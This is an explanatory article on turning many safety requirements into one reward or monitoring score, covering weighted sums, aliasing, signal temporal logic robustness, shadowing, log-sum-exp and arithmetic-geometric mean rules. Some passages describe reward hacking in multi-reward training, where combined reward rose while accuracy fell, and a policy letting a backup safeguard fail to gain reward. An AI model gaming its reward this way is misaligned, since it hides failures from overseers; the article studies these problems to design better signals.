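# Combining many safety requirements into one training signal, and what the combination hides

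## From many requirements to one number

Systems trained by machine learning usually have to meet several requirements at once. A warehouse robot has to keep its distance from people, limit its speed, finish its round before its battery runs out and arrive on time. A chatbot has to answer correctly, in the format the user asked for, without helping anyone build a bomb. But most training algorithms use a single number per behaviour, as do many of the programs that monitor these systems in use. Someone has to choose how to combine the scores into one number, and that choice determines which failures an engineer can still identify from the result.

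A *requirement* is one thing the system must do or avoid. Its *margin* is a score that is positive when a behaviour meets the requirement, negative when the behaviour breaks it, and further from zero the clearer the case. A behaviour's *profile* is the list of its margins on all the requirements. A *combining rule* is a function that turns a profile into one number, the *combined signal*.

### Policies, rewards and monitors

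A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do next, and *reinforcement learning* is a way of improving that rule by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains both with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At every step the thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a *reward* of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. At first it switches the heater at random. Heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, and the learning algorithm makes the choices that earn more reward more likely, so after many rounds the thermostat has a sensible policy. A robot's policy is usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to motor commands. A language model is itself the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

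The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write such a line for "a helpful answer", so developers train a second network, a *reward model*, to supply the number. Human judges, or other language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and training adjusts the scores until the formula 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) predicts how often judges prefer the first answer to the second. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so one answer's score means nothing by itself. Some information is also lost before training starts. A judge may pick an answer because it is accurate and despite its rudeness, but the record shows only which answer the judge picked.

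*MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a *runtime monitor* as a program that observes a system in real time and checks its behaviour against formally specified properties. The monitor does no training. Some monitors return only yes or no, while others return a real-valued score for how well the system is doing. Roboticists use monitors when a system is too complex for anyone to prove safe in advance. In the arrangement *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes, the monitor detects a violation and a recovery routine then returns the robot to safe, possibly degraded, operation.

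### Why training needs one number

The reason sits in the update step. Most reinforcement learning of language models, and a good deal of it in robotics, uses policy-gradient algorithms. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the network, τ for one complete behaviour (a delivery run, say, or an answer) and R(τ) for its total reward. The aim is to raise J(θ), the average reward that the policy earns. Lambert derives the direction in which to move the parameters:

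$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t, and each gradient term is the change to the parameters that would make that action more probable. The world's response to an action does not depend on θ, so the formula has no term for it. The training algorithm runs the policy, computes the parameter change that would make the whole behaviour more likely, and multiplies that change by R. A large positive reward therefore shifts the policy strongly towards the behaviour, and a negative reward shifts it away.

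In practice, before multiplying, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from R, often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better one attempt did than the others. Four answers with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 average 1, so their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

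The formula uses R as a multiplier. If a profile of four margins replaces R, the formula gives four separate updates, which may well point in opposite directions, but the network has only one set of parameters to change. Someone still has to decide how to add the updates together. Maximising has the same problem, because neither of the lists (0.9, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.1) is larger than the other.

Designers also use a single number by convention, and the convention has a lot of good engineering behind it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that standard rewards suit dynamic programming, a technique that computes the value of a situation from the value of the situations that follow it, and therefore fit many existing algorithms. They also catalogue other ways to write down a goal, including constrained goals, which keep some quantities within limits, and lexicographic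 goals, in which the first requirement outranks any amount of the second. They class both as more expressive than a standard reward.

### Three runs of a warehouse robot

In this example, the warehouse robot has four margins: distance from people, speed, battery and arrival on time. Each ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 at the limit. If the distance limit is two metres and −1 means contact, a margin of −0.2 means the robot came within 1.6 metres of somebody. Here are three runs.

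| Run | Distance from people | Speed | Battery | Arrival on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In run A, the robot passes too close to a person but does well on the other three requirements. In run B, it breaks all four requirements by the same modest amount. Only run C meets all four, each by a small margin.

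A is at least as good as B on all four requirements and better on three, and C is better than B on all four. Comparing A and C is harder. A has the higher margin on three requirements but breaks the fourth, which is about distance from people. A combining rule that ranks A above C rewards the robot for passing people too closely, as long as it moves quickly and saves its battery.

Somebody also has to choose the scales, and that choice is easy to miss once the numbers are in a table. Shortfalls of 0.2 on distance and 0.2 on battery charge look equally bad only because of where that person put −1 on each scale.

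### What goes missing

Suppose a supervisor in the warehouse has a display that shows a single number, and it reads −0.2. She cannot tell which requirement the robot broke. That number could come from a near miss with a person or from a late parcel, and she would want to respond to those differently.

She also may not be able to tell how many requirements failed, which matters as much for diagnosing the problem as for judging its severity. A single broken requirement, as in run A, suggests a local fault such as a badly planned corner, while four broken at once suggest a common cause, perhaps an overloaded robot or a bad sensor.

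A number for a whole run can also lose *when* the failure happened and *for how long* it lasted. Yamaguchi and colleagues give a small example with a standard feedback controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run stays below the limit and scores +0.048, the distance between the limit and the output at its closest approach. Another run overshoots and scores −0.198, the largest amount by which the output exceeds the limit. The output therefore peaked at 1.298. It may have touched that value for an instant or stayed there all afternoon, and the score would be −0.198 in both cases. (The formulas behind such scores belong to signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time.)

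The last piece of information lost is what the system traded for what, and this loss shows up only when someone compares two scores. If the robot's combined signal rises from one week to the next, the robot may have improved all round, or it may have become more punctual by passing closer to people, and the signal alone doesn't show which. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data from preferences, describes the same problem in chatbots. Training on one unified reward favours the sub-goals that are easiest to optimise, to the detriment of the others, for instance when helpfulness competes with harmlessness or completeness with conciseness.

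### Counting the profiles

A rule that combines many requirements into one number can discard a lot of information. Even if we record only pass or fail and ignore the sizes of the margins, ten requirements allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different profiles.

Adding up the passes with equal weights gives a whole number from 0 to 10, so 1,024 profiles share 11 values. The most common score is 5, which 252 different profiles receive. Even a score of 9 can come from ten profiles, one for each requirement that could have failed. *Aliasing* is when different profiles receive the same combined signal.

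An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if the behaviour meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. All 1,023 failing profiles therefore score 0, whether the behaviour missed one requirement or all ten. If every profile were equally likely, the full profile would carry 10 bits of information, the sum about 2.7 bits and the all-or-nothing signal about a hundredth of a bit.

Later steps cannot undo this. Gans (2026) makes the point about prediction systems in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. If training gives a high-risk case and a low-risk case nearly the same score, any later decision rule that uses only that score must treat them nearly the same, whatever the threshold.

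But combining requirements into one number does not have to cause aliasing. If the ten requirements have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the score is the sum of the weights of those that the behaviour meets, every profile has its own score between 0 and 1,023. In binary, each digit of the score shows whether the behaviour met a particular requirement. For example, 513 is 1000000001, which means that the behaviour met only the first and tenth requirements.

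With two or more graded, real-valued margins, no continuous rule can give every profile its own number. Along any closed loop of profiles, the signal must return to its starting value, so it repeats values along the way. A designer can still round each margin to one of a hundred levels and use powers of a hundred as the weights, which gives every rounded profile its own number. A clever encoding can therefore solve aliasing, but aliasing is not the whole problem.

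### The ranking nobody chose

Every encoding produces a complete ranking. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so any two profiles are also ranked or tied, including pairs that nobody has thought about.

Ten pass/fail requirements give 523,776 pairs of different profiles. In 58,025 of them, one profile meets everything the other meets and something more, and hardly anyone would dispute the order. In the remaining 465,751, or 89 per cent, each profile meets at least one requirement that the other breaks, so somebody has to decide which is worse. Choosing the weights settles all of these cases at once. If the weights double from 1 to 512, a behaviour that meets only the tenth requirement (512 points) outranks one that meets the other nine and misses the tenth (511 points). That ranking may be right if the tenth requirement is "do not crush anyone", but it is an accident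 if the designer numbered the requirements in the order they came up at a meeting.

Training raises average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. Compare a policy that meets all ten requirements half the time and none of them the other half with a policy that always meets nine and always misses the tenth. Under the doubling weights, the erratic policy averages 511.5 and beats the steady one at 511. Under equal weights, the erratic policy averages 5 and loses to the steady one at 9.

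Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward computed from the latest experience can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the classical utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over when the same experience comes before two different futures. The most relevant axiom here is *completeness*, which requires the preferences to favour one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Being indifferent means having compared the two and judged them equally good, as someone might with an apple and a banana. Someone who has no view on how to weigh justice against mercy has not made that judgement. When an equal-weight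 sum gives 252 profiles the same score, it treats them as equally good, whether or not anyone has compared them.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that anyone who writes down a reward function rules out incomparable values, whether or not they mean to. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's example that a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater.

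If a robot can only pass close to a person or arrive late, it will do one or the other, and its behaviour will imply a ranking of the two. That does not mean a designer should fix an exchange rate in advance for every conceivable pair of requirements, including those the robot never has to choose between. In cases nobody has thought through, the designer may want the robot to stop and call for a human, but a combined signal has no value that stands for "undecided".

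### A learner's loss and an overseer's loss

Missing information does two kinds of damage, and they need not come together.

The all-or-nothing rule can leave a model with nothing to learn from on a hard prompt. Suppose we sample eight answers and all eight fail. Every reward is 0, so the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the update is zero. Even if one of the eight met nine requirements out of ten, the algorithm has no way to favour it. The same signal is much more useful to an overseer, because any failure turns the 1 into a 0.

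A combined signal can hide a problem from an overseer even when it gives the learner plenty of direction. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a language-model experiment in which the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while answer accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Anyone who followed only the combined reward would have thought training was going well.

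The doubling weights work well for an overseer but badly for training. An overseer can write 513 in binary and recover the whole profile. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline from the score and multiplies, without decoding it. The requirement with weight 1 accounts for one part in 1,023 of the signal's range, so in any batch where the heavier requirements vary, the push towards meeting it almost disappears.

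## Scoring by the worst requirement

A designer who wants to catch every run that violates a requirement can score each run by its lowest margin. In the warehouse example, runs A and B both score −0.2 and run C scores 0.1, so C, the only run that meets all four requirements, ranks first. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, and the robot cannot make up for passing too close to a person by saving its battery.

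That is the whole rule when the four margins are already computed. But most requirements on a robot cover a stretch of time. For example, the robot must stay at least two metres from people throughout its round, reach the dock before the round ends, and drive slowly until it has left the aisle. Engineers often write such requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL). The standard method for scoring an STL formula uses minimums and maximums at every level of the formula.

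### Writing and scoring a formula

The smallest formula compares a measured quantity with a limit, for example d ≥ 2 for "the nearest person is at least two metres away". Three operations build larger formulas from smaller ones:

$$\varphi ::= x \ge c \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

An STL formula is a comparison, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until", where the switch from the first to the second has to come between times a and b. "Or", "always" and "eventually" are shorthand for combinations of these. *Robustness*, written ρ, is a number that measures how strongly a run meets or breaks a formula. The rules in this table follow *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026).

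| Formula | In words | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x is at least c | x − c |
| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | always φ, from a to b | the lowest score of φ at any time in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | eventually φ, between a and b | the highest score of φ at any time in the window |
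| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₁ until φ₂ | for each possible switching time, the smaller of φ₂'s score then and φ₁'s lowest score up to then; of these, the highest |

Fainekos and Pappas developed this scoring method for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). Donzé and Maler adapted it to STL in 2010.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, point out that the rule for "and" fixes most of the other rules in the table if "not" flips the sign and equivalent formulas must get equal scores. "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)", so if "and" takes the minimum, "or" must take the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over all the instants in the window, and "eventually" is an "or" over them.

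### A five-step run

Suppose the robot has five steps to reach its dock and must stay at least two metres from people throughout. It reaches the dock when it comes within a metre of it. If d is its distance from the nearest person and g is its distance from the dock, the formula is G[0,4](d ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,4](g ≤ 1).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, in metres | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
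| d − 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| g, in metres | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 − g | −5.0 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

"Always" takes the lowest value of d − 2, which is 0.5 at step 2. "Eventually" takes the highest value of 1 − g, which is 0.3 at step 3. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the run scores 0.3, which comes from only one of the ten measurements.

Now suppose somebody walks up to the docked robot, so that d at step 4 is 1.5 instead of 3.6. "Always" now gives −0.5, and so does the whole formula. If the designer meant that the robot must keep its distance only until it docks, the right formula is (d ≥ 2) U[0,4] (g ≤ 1). A switch at step 3 scores 0.3, the smaller of the dock score (0.3) and the lowest distance score so far (0.5). A switch at any other step scores less, so the run scores 0.3 again, unaffected by the visitor at step 4.

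### How much disturbance a run can absorb

The 0.3 means that the run still meets its original formula even if every distance in the table is wrong by less than 0.3 metres in the most harmful direction.

Fainekos and Pappas measure how far apart two runs are by the largest gap between them at any instant. They define the true robustness of a run as its distance from the nearest run with the opposite verdict. Calculating this distance directly is usually impractical, but they proved that the minimum-and-maximum calculation never overstates it. The two values are equal when a run meets a formula built only from "and" and "always".

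The calculation can underestimate robustness when a requirement contains "or". In one published example, a quantity stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each half of the requirement leaves room for an error of 1, so the score is 1. But the quantity could move anywhere between −2 and 2 before both halves failed, so the true robustness is 2. A more extreme case is the requirement "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", which no disturbance could break but which scores 0 at x = 0. A positive score still guarantees that the run meets the formula, and a negative score guarantees that it breaks it, but a score of zero can occur in either case.

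*Soundness* means that the sign of the score gives the correct verdict on the formula as written. If the formula has the wrong distance limit, the score will still be sound, but the verdict will be about the wrong requirement.

The disturbances here are errors in measured values. Errors in timing need a separate calculation, as Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*. They give the example of a pedestrian who may arrive earlier or later than a robot's plan assumes. In one of their simulations, a vehicle had to reach one zone between steps 10 and 14 and another between steps 19 and 23. A plan optimised to tolerate early events could absorb a shift of ten steps early but none late. A plan optimised for both directions tolerated four steps either way.

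### Shadowing

Run A breaks one requirement and run B breaks four, but both score −0.2. If the robot in run A had passed slightly closer to the person, with a margin of −0.21, run A would rank below run B despite its three good margins.

Varnai and Dimarogonas call the underlying effect the *shadowing problem*. Raising one margin in an "and" does not raise the combined score unless that margin was the only lowest one. Suppose the training algorithm starts from run B and samples four attempts. One fixes the speed, another the battery, another the arrival time, and the last fixes all three. None of them changes the distance from people, so all four score −0.2, every advantage is zero, and the policy does not change. A learner that could have reached a good run by fixing one requirement at a time gets no credit for any of those steps.

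Varnai and Dimarogonas want a rule under which, when all margins are equal, improving any one of them raises the score. The minimum does not have this property, and the smooth and averaged rules in the next section are intended to provide it.

The score can also hide a worsening requirement from an overseer. While run A's distance margin stands at −0.2, its battery margin can drop from 0.8 to −0.19 without changing the score. So during one violation, the score doesn't reveal another unless the new one is worse. A monitor can also record which requirement and which instant set the score, but that information is separate from the score itself.

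Shadowing also happens over time. "Always" takes the minimum over all time steps, so one step too close to a person scores the same as a hundred such steps. The same thing happens when the requirement is met. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta give an example where a signal must stay above 0.5 for five steps. A signal that stays at 0.6 and one that stays at 1 except for a single dip to 0.6 both score 0.1.

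Whether that is a flaw depends on the requirement. If the robot must never touch anyone, one contact is a failure, and the designer may be content to give it the full penalty. Much of the harm from noise or heat comes from how long the exposure lasts, so the designer would have to add a limit on total exposure to the formula.

### Losing a spare safeguard

Taking the maximum can hide the loss of a backup. Suppose a robot has a laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper, and either is enough to stop it in time. The requirement is "scanner or bumper", and the combined score is the larger of their two margins. Both margins are 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If the bumper breaks and its margin falls to −1, the score stays at 0.8. If the scanner later fails too, the score drops straight from 0.8 to −1, and anyone watching only the score gets no warning.

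This looks odd for a score that measures how much disturbance a run can absorb, but it follows from how Fainekos and Pappas define a disturbance. It may shift every measurement at every instant, up to a given size. A disturbance slightly larger than 0.8 can therefore defeat both safeguards at once, just as it can defeat the scanner alone, so the spare bumper adds no protection against it. But engineers install a second safeguard because they expect the two to fail separately, and the score does not cover separate failures.

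The score for "eventually" has the same limitation, since "eventually" is an "or" over time. Mehdipour and colleagues compare a signal that stays above its target for four steps with one that gets there for a single step, and the standard score is the same for both. Yet a brief disturbance at the wrong moment would keep the second signal from meeting the requirement, while the first would still meet it.

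In training, the policy gets no extra reward for keeping the second safeguard working. If keeping it working uses time or battery, and the formula also has requirements on those, letting the safeguard fail can even increase the reward. The designer can replace "or" with "and", but then a run with one broken safeguard counts as a violation, which may be stricter than anyone intended. Alternatively, the designer can keep "or" and monitor the two margins separately.

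### Why the margins need common units

Comparing two margins assumes they are on comparable scales. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5, and whose battery, between 0 and 100 per cent, must exceed 30. At position 6 with the battery at 80, the margins are 1 and 50, so the score, which is the smaller of the two, is 1. If the position doesn't change, the score stays at 1 until the battery falls below 31, less than one percentage point above its limit.

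Dividing each margin by the width of its range turns 1 and 50 into 0.1 and 0.5. The battery now sets the score as soon as its charge falls below 40 per cent, which gives an overseer some time to act. Mehdipour and colleagues consider this kind of normalisation essential in practice.

Poorly chosen units don't affect soundness, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the score is below zero will raise the same alarms whether the margins are in metres, feet or a mixture. Units matter when someone uses the size of the score to rank runs, reward them or search for failures.

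The clearest measurements of the damage come from searching for failures. In *falsification*, a program tries one input after another in a simulator, using the robustness score for a requirement to guide the search toward a negative score. An input that scores below zero is a counterexample, meaning that it makes the system break the requirement. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) studied this on a simulated car with automatic transmission. One requirement was that for 30 seconds the speed stays below a limit and the engine stays below 4,780 revolutions per minute. The program could vary the throttle and the brake.

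They then changed only the unit of speed, in both the simulator's output and the requirement, so every input that had broken the requirement still broke it. For one version of the requirement, Breach, a leading falsification tool, found a counterexample in all 30 attempts when they divided speed by 100, compared with 7 of 30 in the original units. When they multiplied speed by 10 or by 1,000, it found none.

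The proposed remedy is to keep the margins separate during the search. In each round, the program picks one of the two requirements and tries to break it. It treats this choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The reward for a requirement is the fraction of its initial margin that the search has removed so far. Because this is a ratio, the units cancel. On the version where Breach succeeded in 30, 7, 0 and 0 attempts, the bandit method succeeded in 30, 26, 27 and 29.

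Another of their results shows that normalisation can make the search less successful. Multiplying speed by 10 put it on roughly the same scale as engine revolutions, but cut Breach's average across five versions of the requirement from 11.2 successes to 0.4. The engine limit was impossible to break in the simulator. Once the scales matched, the engine margin was often the lower one, so the search concentrated on reducing it and neglected the speed. Common units make the minimum a meaningful comparison, but the lowest margin may still belong to a requirement that the search cannot break.

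### Where the minimum works well

The case for the minimum as a training reward comes largely from Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They wrote robot tasks in a logic much like STL, but without compulsory time limits, and used the robustness of the whole run as its reward. In their first simulated task, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay within 0.2 of it while avoiding two round obstacles. With d_g for the distance from the goal, d₁ and d₂ for the distances from the obstacles' centres and r₁ and r₂ for their radii, the reward was

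$$\min\Big(\max_{t}\,\min_{t' \ge t}\,(0.2 - d_g(t')),\;\; \min_{t}\,(d_1(t) - r_1),\;\; \min_{t}\,(d_2(t) - r_2)\Big)$$

The max–min pair encodes "eventually always" by finding the moment after which the arm stays closest to the goal. The second task had three obstacles and three goals, which the arm had to visit in a fixed order.

Li and colleagues compared the robustness reward with two hand-made ones. The first gave fixed points for reaching goals and fixed penalties for hitting obstacles, and the second was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a systematic search. Each comparison used four random seeds. On the simple task, the well-tuned weighted sum did about as well as the robustness reward. On the three-goal task, the robustness reward did clearly better than the weighted sum, and the fixed-points reward produced no useful policy. The comparison may favour the robustness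 reward, because they graded every policy by robustness, which only that reward trained policies to maximise. They justify this by noting that positive robustness guarantees a completed task, whereas the totals of the other rewards have no such fixed meaning.

Their test on a physical robot is easier to judge. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and then opening it. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten of its test trials, while the policy trained on a hand-tuned weighted sum never learned when to open the gripper. The test was small and included only one alternative method, and the researchers note that an exhaustive search for better weights was not feasible on the real robot. The successful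 arm also quivered slightly, because the formula contained no limit on joint effort.

Li and colleagues credit the result to the fact that only the smallest margin affects the reward at any moment, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call a problem. Li and colleagues see it as a benefit because the robot works on whatever is holding the task back. With a weighted sum, too much weight on reaching the slot can outweigh the gripper's timing. The two views are compatible. The minimum directs the learner to the right problem if its random attempts sometimes improve the worst requirement, but it gives no guidance if they rarely do, or if improvement takes simultaneous progress on several requirements. Li and colleagues also concede that their reward is sensitive to scale. They had to rescale the gripper's position, which ran from 0 to 100, by hand.

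The minimum is also practical for large projects because it gives the same result however a team groups the requirements. One subteam can score braking and another can score navigation, and the lower of their two scores is the minimum over all the requirements. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that a rule with the property they want cannot also be independent of grouping.

Shadowing does much less harm when a planning program can compare whole plans, because the planner doesn't depend on small rewards along the way. Smith and Leahy use the standard robustness in this way to plan for teams of robots. In their example, a robot with an infrared sensor must spend two time units in a green region within the first five, and a robot with a camera must keep returning to a blue region for a hundred time units. Robustness is the number of suitable robots present beyond the number required. They give the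 exact minimums and maximums to a solver that handles logic and arithmetic together, because smooth approximations lose soundness and the guarantee of finding the best plan. The solver took 50 to 96 per cent less time than SCIP, an open-source program for the usual approach, but the commercial program Gurobi was faster than both.

Even a perfect planner cannot choose between plans with the same worst margin. When Mehdipour and colleagues used the Gurobi solver to find the most robust route through two target regions and around an obstacle, it produced two routes with the same best score of 1. Both routes reached that score in each target region at only one time step, because staying longer would not have raised the score.

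## Smooth and averaged replacements for the minimum

The minimum does not change when any requirement other than the worst one improves. It also has a kink wherever two requirements tie for worst. For example, the score might depend only on the speed margin on one side of the tie and only on the battery margin on the other. Kinks cause trouble for programs that plan by *gradient ascent*, which means repeatedly making the small change to a plan that would raise the score fastest.

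Researchers have proposed several replacements that take all the margins into account, remove the kink, or do both. With most of them, an overseer may no longer be able to tell from the sign of the score whether a run met its requirements.

### Log-sum-exp

The best-known replacement turns each margin into an exponential, adds the exponentials up and takes a logarithm. For margins ρ₁ to ρₘ it is

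$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k\rho_i}$$

where k is a positive number, the *sharpness*. The exponential makes the lowest margin dominate. In run A with k = 10, the distance margin of −0.2 contributes 7.39 to the sum, while the other three margins together contribute 0.01. The score comes out at −0.200.

When one margin changes slightly, the score changes by roughly that amount multiplied by the margin's share of the sum. In run B all four requirements have a share of 25 per cent, so a learner that starts there can raise its score by fixing one requirement at a time. Raising the speed margin from −0.2 to 0.1 lifts the score from −0.339 to −0.312. But in run A the distance requirement makes up 99.9 per cent of the sum, and raising the speed margin by 0.1 adds only 0.00002. Log-sum-exp removes shadowing when the margins are level, but most of it returns when one margin is well below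 the rest.

The rule wrongly gives run C a negative score, −0.039, even though C meets all four requirements. If all m margins equal ρ, the sum is m·e^(−kρ) and the score is ρ − ln(m)/k, so the rule understates the minimum by ln(m)/k. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that this is the largest possible error. With four requirements and a sharpness of k = 10, the error can reach 0.139, which is more than run C's margin of 0.1. "Always" requirements increase the error because every time step adds a term to the sum. At the same sharpness, a robot that keeps a steady margin for 1,000 steps gets a score 0.69 below that margin.

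A higher sharpness reduces the error, to 0.014 for four requirements at k = 100. But it also reduces the share of every margin except the lowest, and the curve bends so tightly near a tie that it is practically a kink.

The error can also put runs in the wrong order. Suppose that in one run a robot passes 1.94 metres from a person, which gives a distance margin of −0.03, and all its other margins are 1. This run scores −0.030, higher than the −0.039 of run C, which breaks no requirement. Training would therefore favour the run that breaks the distance requirement.

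### Choosing which way to be wrong

For requirements joined by "and", log-sum-exp never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive score still guarantees that the run met them all. That guarantee disappears when a formula contains "or" or "eventually", because these take a maximum, and the matching formula, (1/k)·ln Σe^(kρᵢ), overestimates it. Suppose a robot has five steps to come within a metre of its dock, and it stays 1.1 metres away for all five. Every margin is −0.1, so the robot fails, but with k = 10 its score is +0.061.

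Gilpin and colleagues keep log-sum-exp for the minimum and use a *soft maximum* instead:

$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, e^{k\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{k\rho_i}}$$

This is a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the largest margins. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the robot that never docks scores −0.1. Both halves of the rule now err downwards, so a positive score guarantees that the run meets the whole formula. For this guarantee, the designer first has to rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single comparisons, which is always possible. A negative score does not establish whether the run meets the formula. The five-step run from the previous section scores 0.266 instead of 0.3. Runs A, B and C involve only "and", so their scores are the same as under log-sum-exp.

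In the test, a simulated wheeled robot had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal, and an optimiser used each rule to improve random initial plans. Gilpin and colleagues then graded the plans by standard robustness. Plans made with their rule averaged 0.174, and those made with log-sum-exp averaged −0.120. The sharpness setting also affected how cautious the robot was. At 2, the robot arrived at its targets early and lingered there. At 10, it found its way through a narrow gap between obstacles, which requires a score close to the exact one because a more pessimistic score could rate every route through the gap as a failure.

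Someone searching for failures wants the opposite guarantee, that a negative score proves a violation. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, call this *reverse soundness*. They obtain it by combining a soft minimum with the log-sum-exp maximum, both of which err upwards. They also show how to add up the errors through all the levels of a formula, so a designer can choose the sharpness from a bound on the error in the final score.

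### Averaging over time

A simpler approach is to score "always" by the average value over the window instead of the lowest. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) did this in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* to save computing time. If the formula contains no "or", planning then becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly enough for a moving robot to keep replanning.

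But in an average, good moments can cancel out bad ones. In the five-step run where a visitor walks up to the docked robot, the distance margins are 2.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.5. They average 0.8, even though the robot ended up half a metre too close. Lindemann and Dimarogonas add separate constraints to the planning problem to rule out such plans.

The averaged score in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015), which is meant to reward promptness, has the same cancellation. If an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking, the standard score for "eventually" is the same whether it takes 1 millisecond or 9.99. The averaged score takes the best value so far at every instant and averages those values over the window. If the airbag's signal jumps from −1 to 1 after 6 milliseconds, the average is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which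 is negative even though the airbag operated in time.

Their solution is to report two numbers, here 0.4 and −0.6, and never add them. A positive number proves that the airbag met its deadline, and that number shrinks as the airbag gets slower, from 0.9 at 1 millisecond to 0.4 at 6. In simulated systems, mostly cars, searches for failures were sometimes several times faster with the refined formulas, and on some benchmarks they found a failure where searches with the original formula had found none.

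### The arithmetic-geometric mean

A training algorithm still needs one number. The *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) rule of Mehdipour and colleagues avoids cancellation by using different formulas for success and failure. With margins scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the score for "and" is

$$\begin{cases}\sqrt[m]{(1+\rho_1)(1+\rho_2)\cdots(1+\rho_m)}\;-\;1 & \text{if every margin is positive}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min(\rho_i,0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

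When a run violates any requirement, the rule averages the shortfalls, counting each requirement the run met as zero. Run A scores −0.05, run B −0.2 and run C 0.1. Only the runs with violations score below zero, and one violation gives a different score from four, which is not the case with the minimum.

For "or", conversely, the rule averages the positive parts if at least one option succeeds. This solves the problem of the spare safeguard. When the scanner and the bumper are both at 0.8, the score is 0.8. If the bumper breaks, the score drops to 0.4, so an overseer can see the failure while the scanner still works. "Eventually" averages over time in the same way, giving a plan credit for every step it spends in the target region.

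That makes plans less likely to fail when the robot's controls are noisy. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a route through two regions, once by maximising AGM and once by maximising a smooth approximation of the minimum. They then added random noise to the controls over 100 simulations at various noise levels. The AGM plan failed 41 per cent of the time, and the smooth-minimum plan failed 58 per cent of the time.

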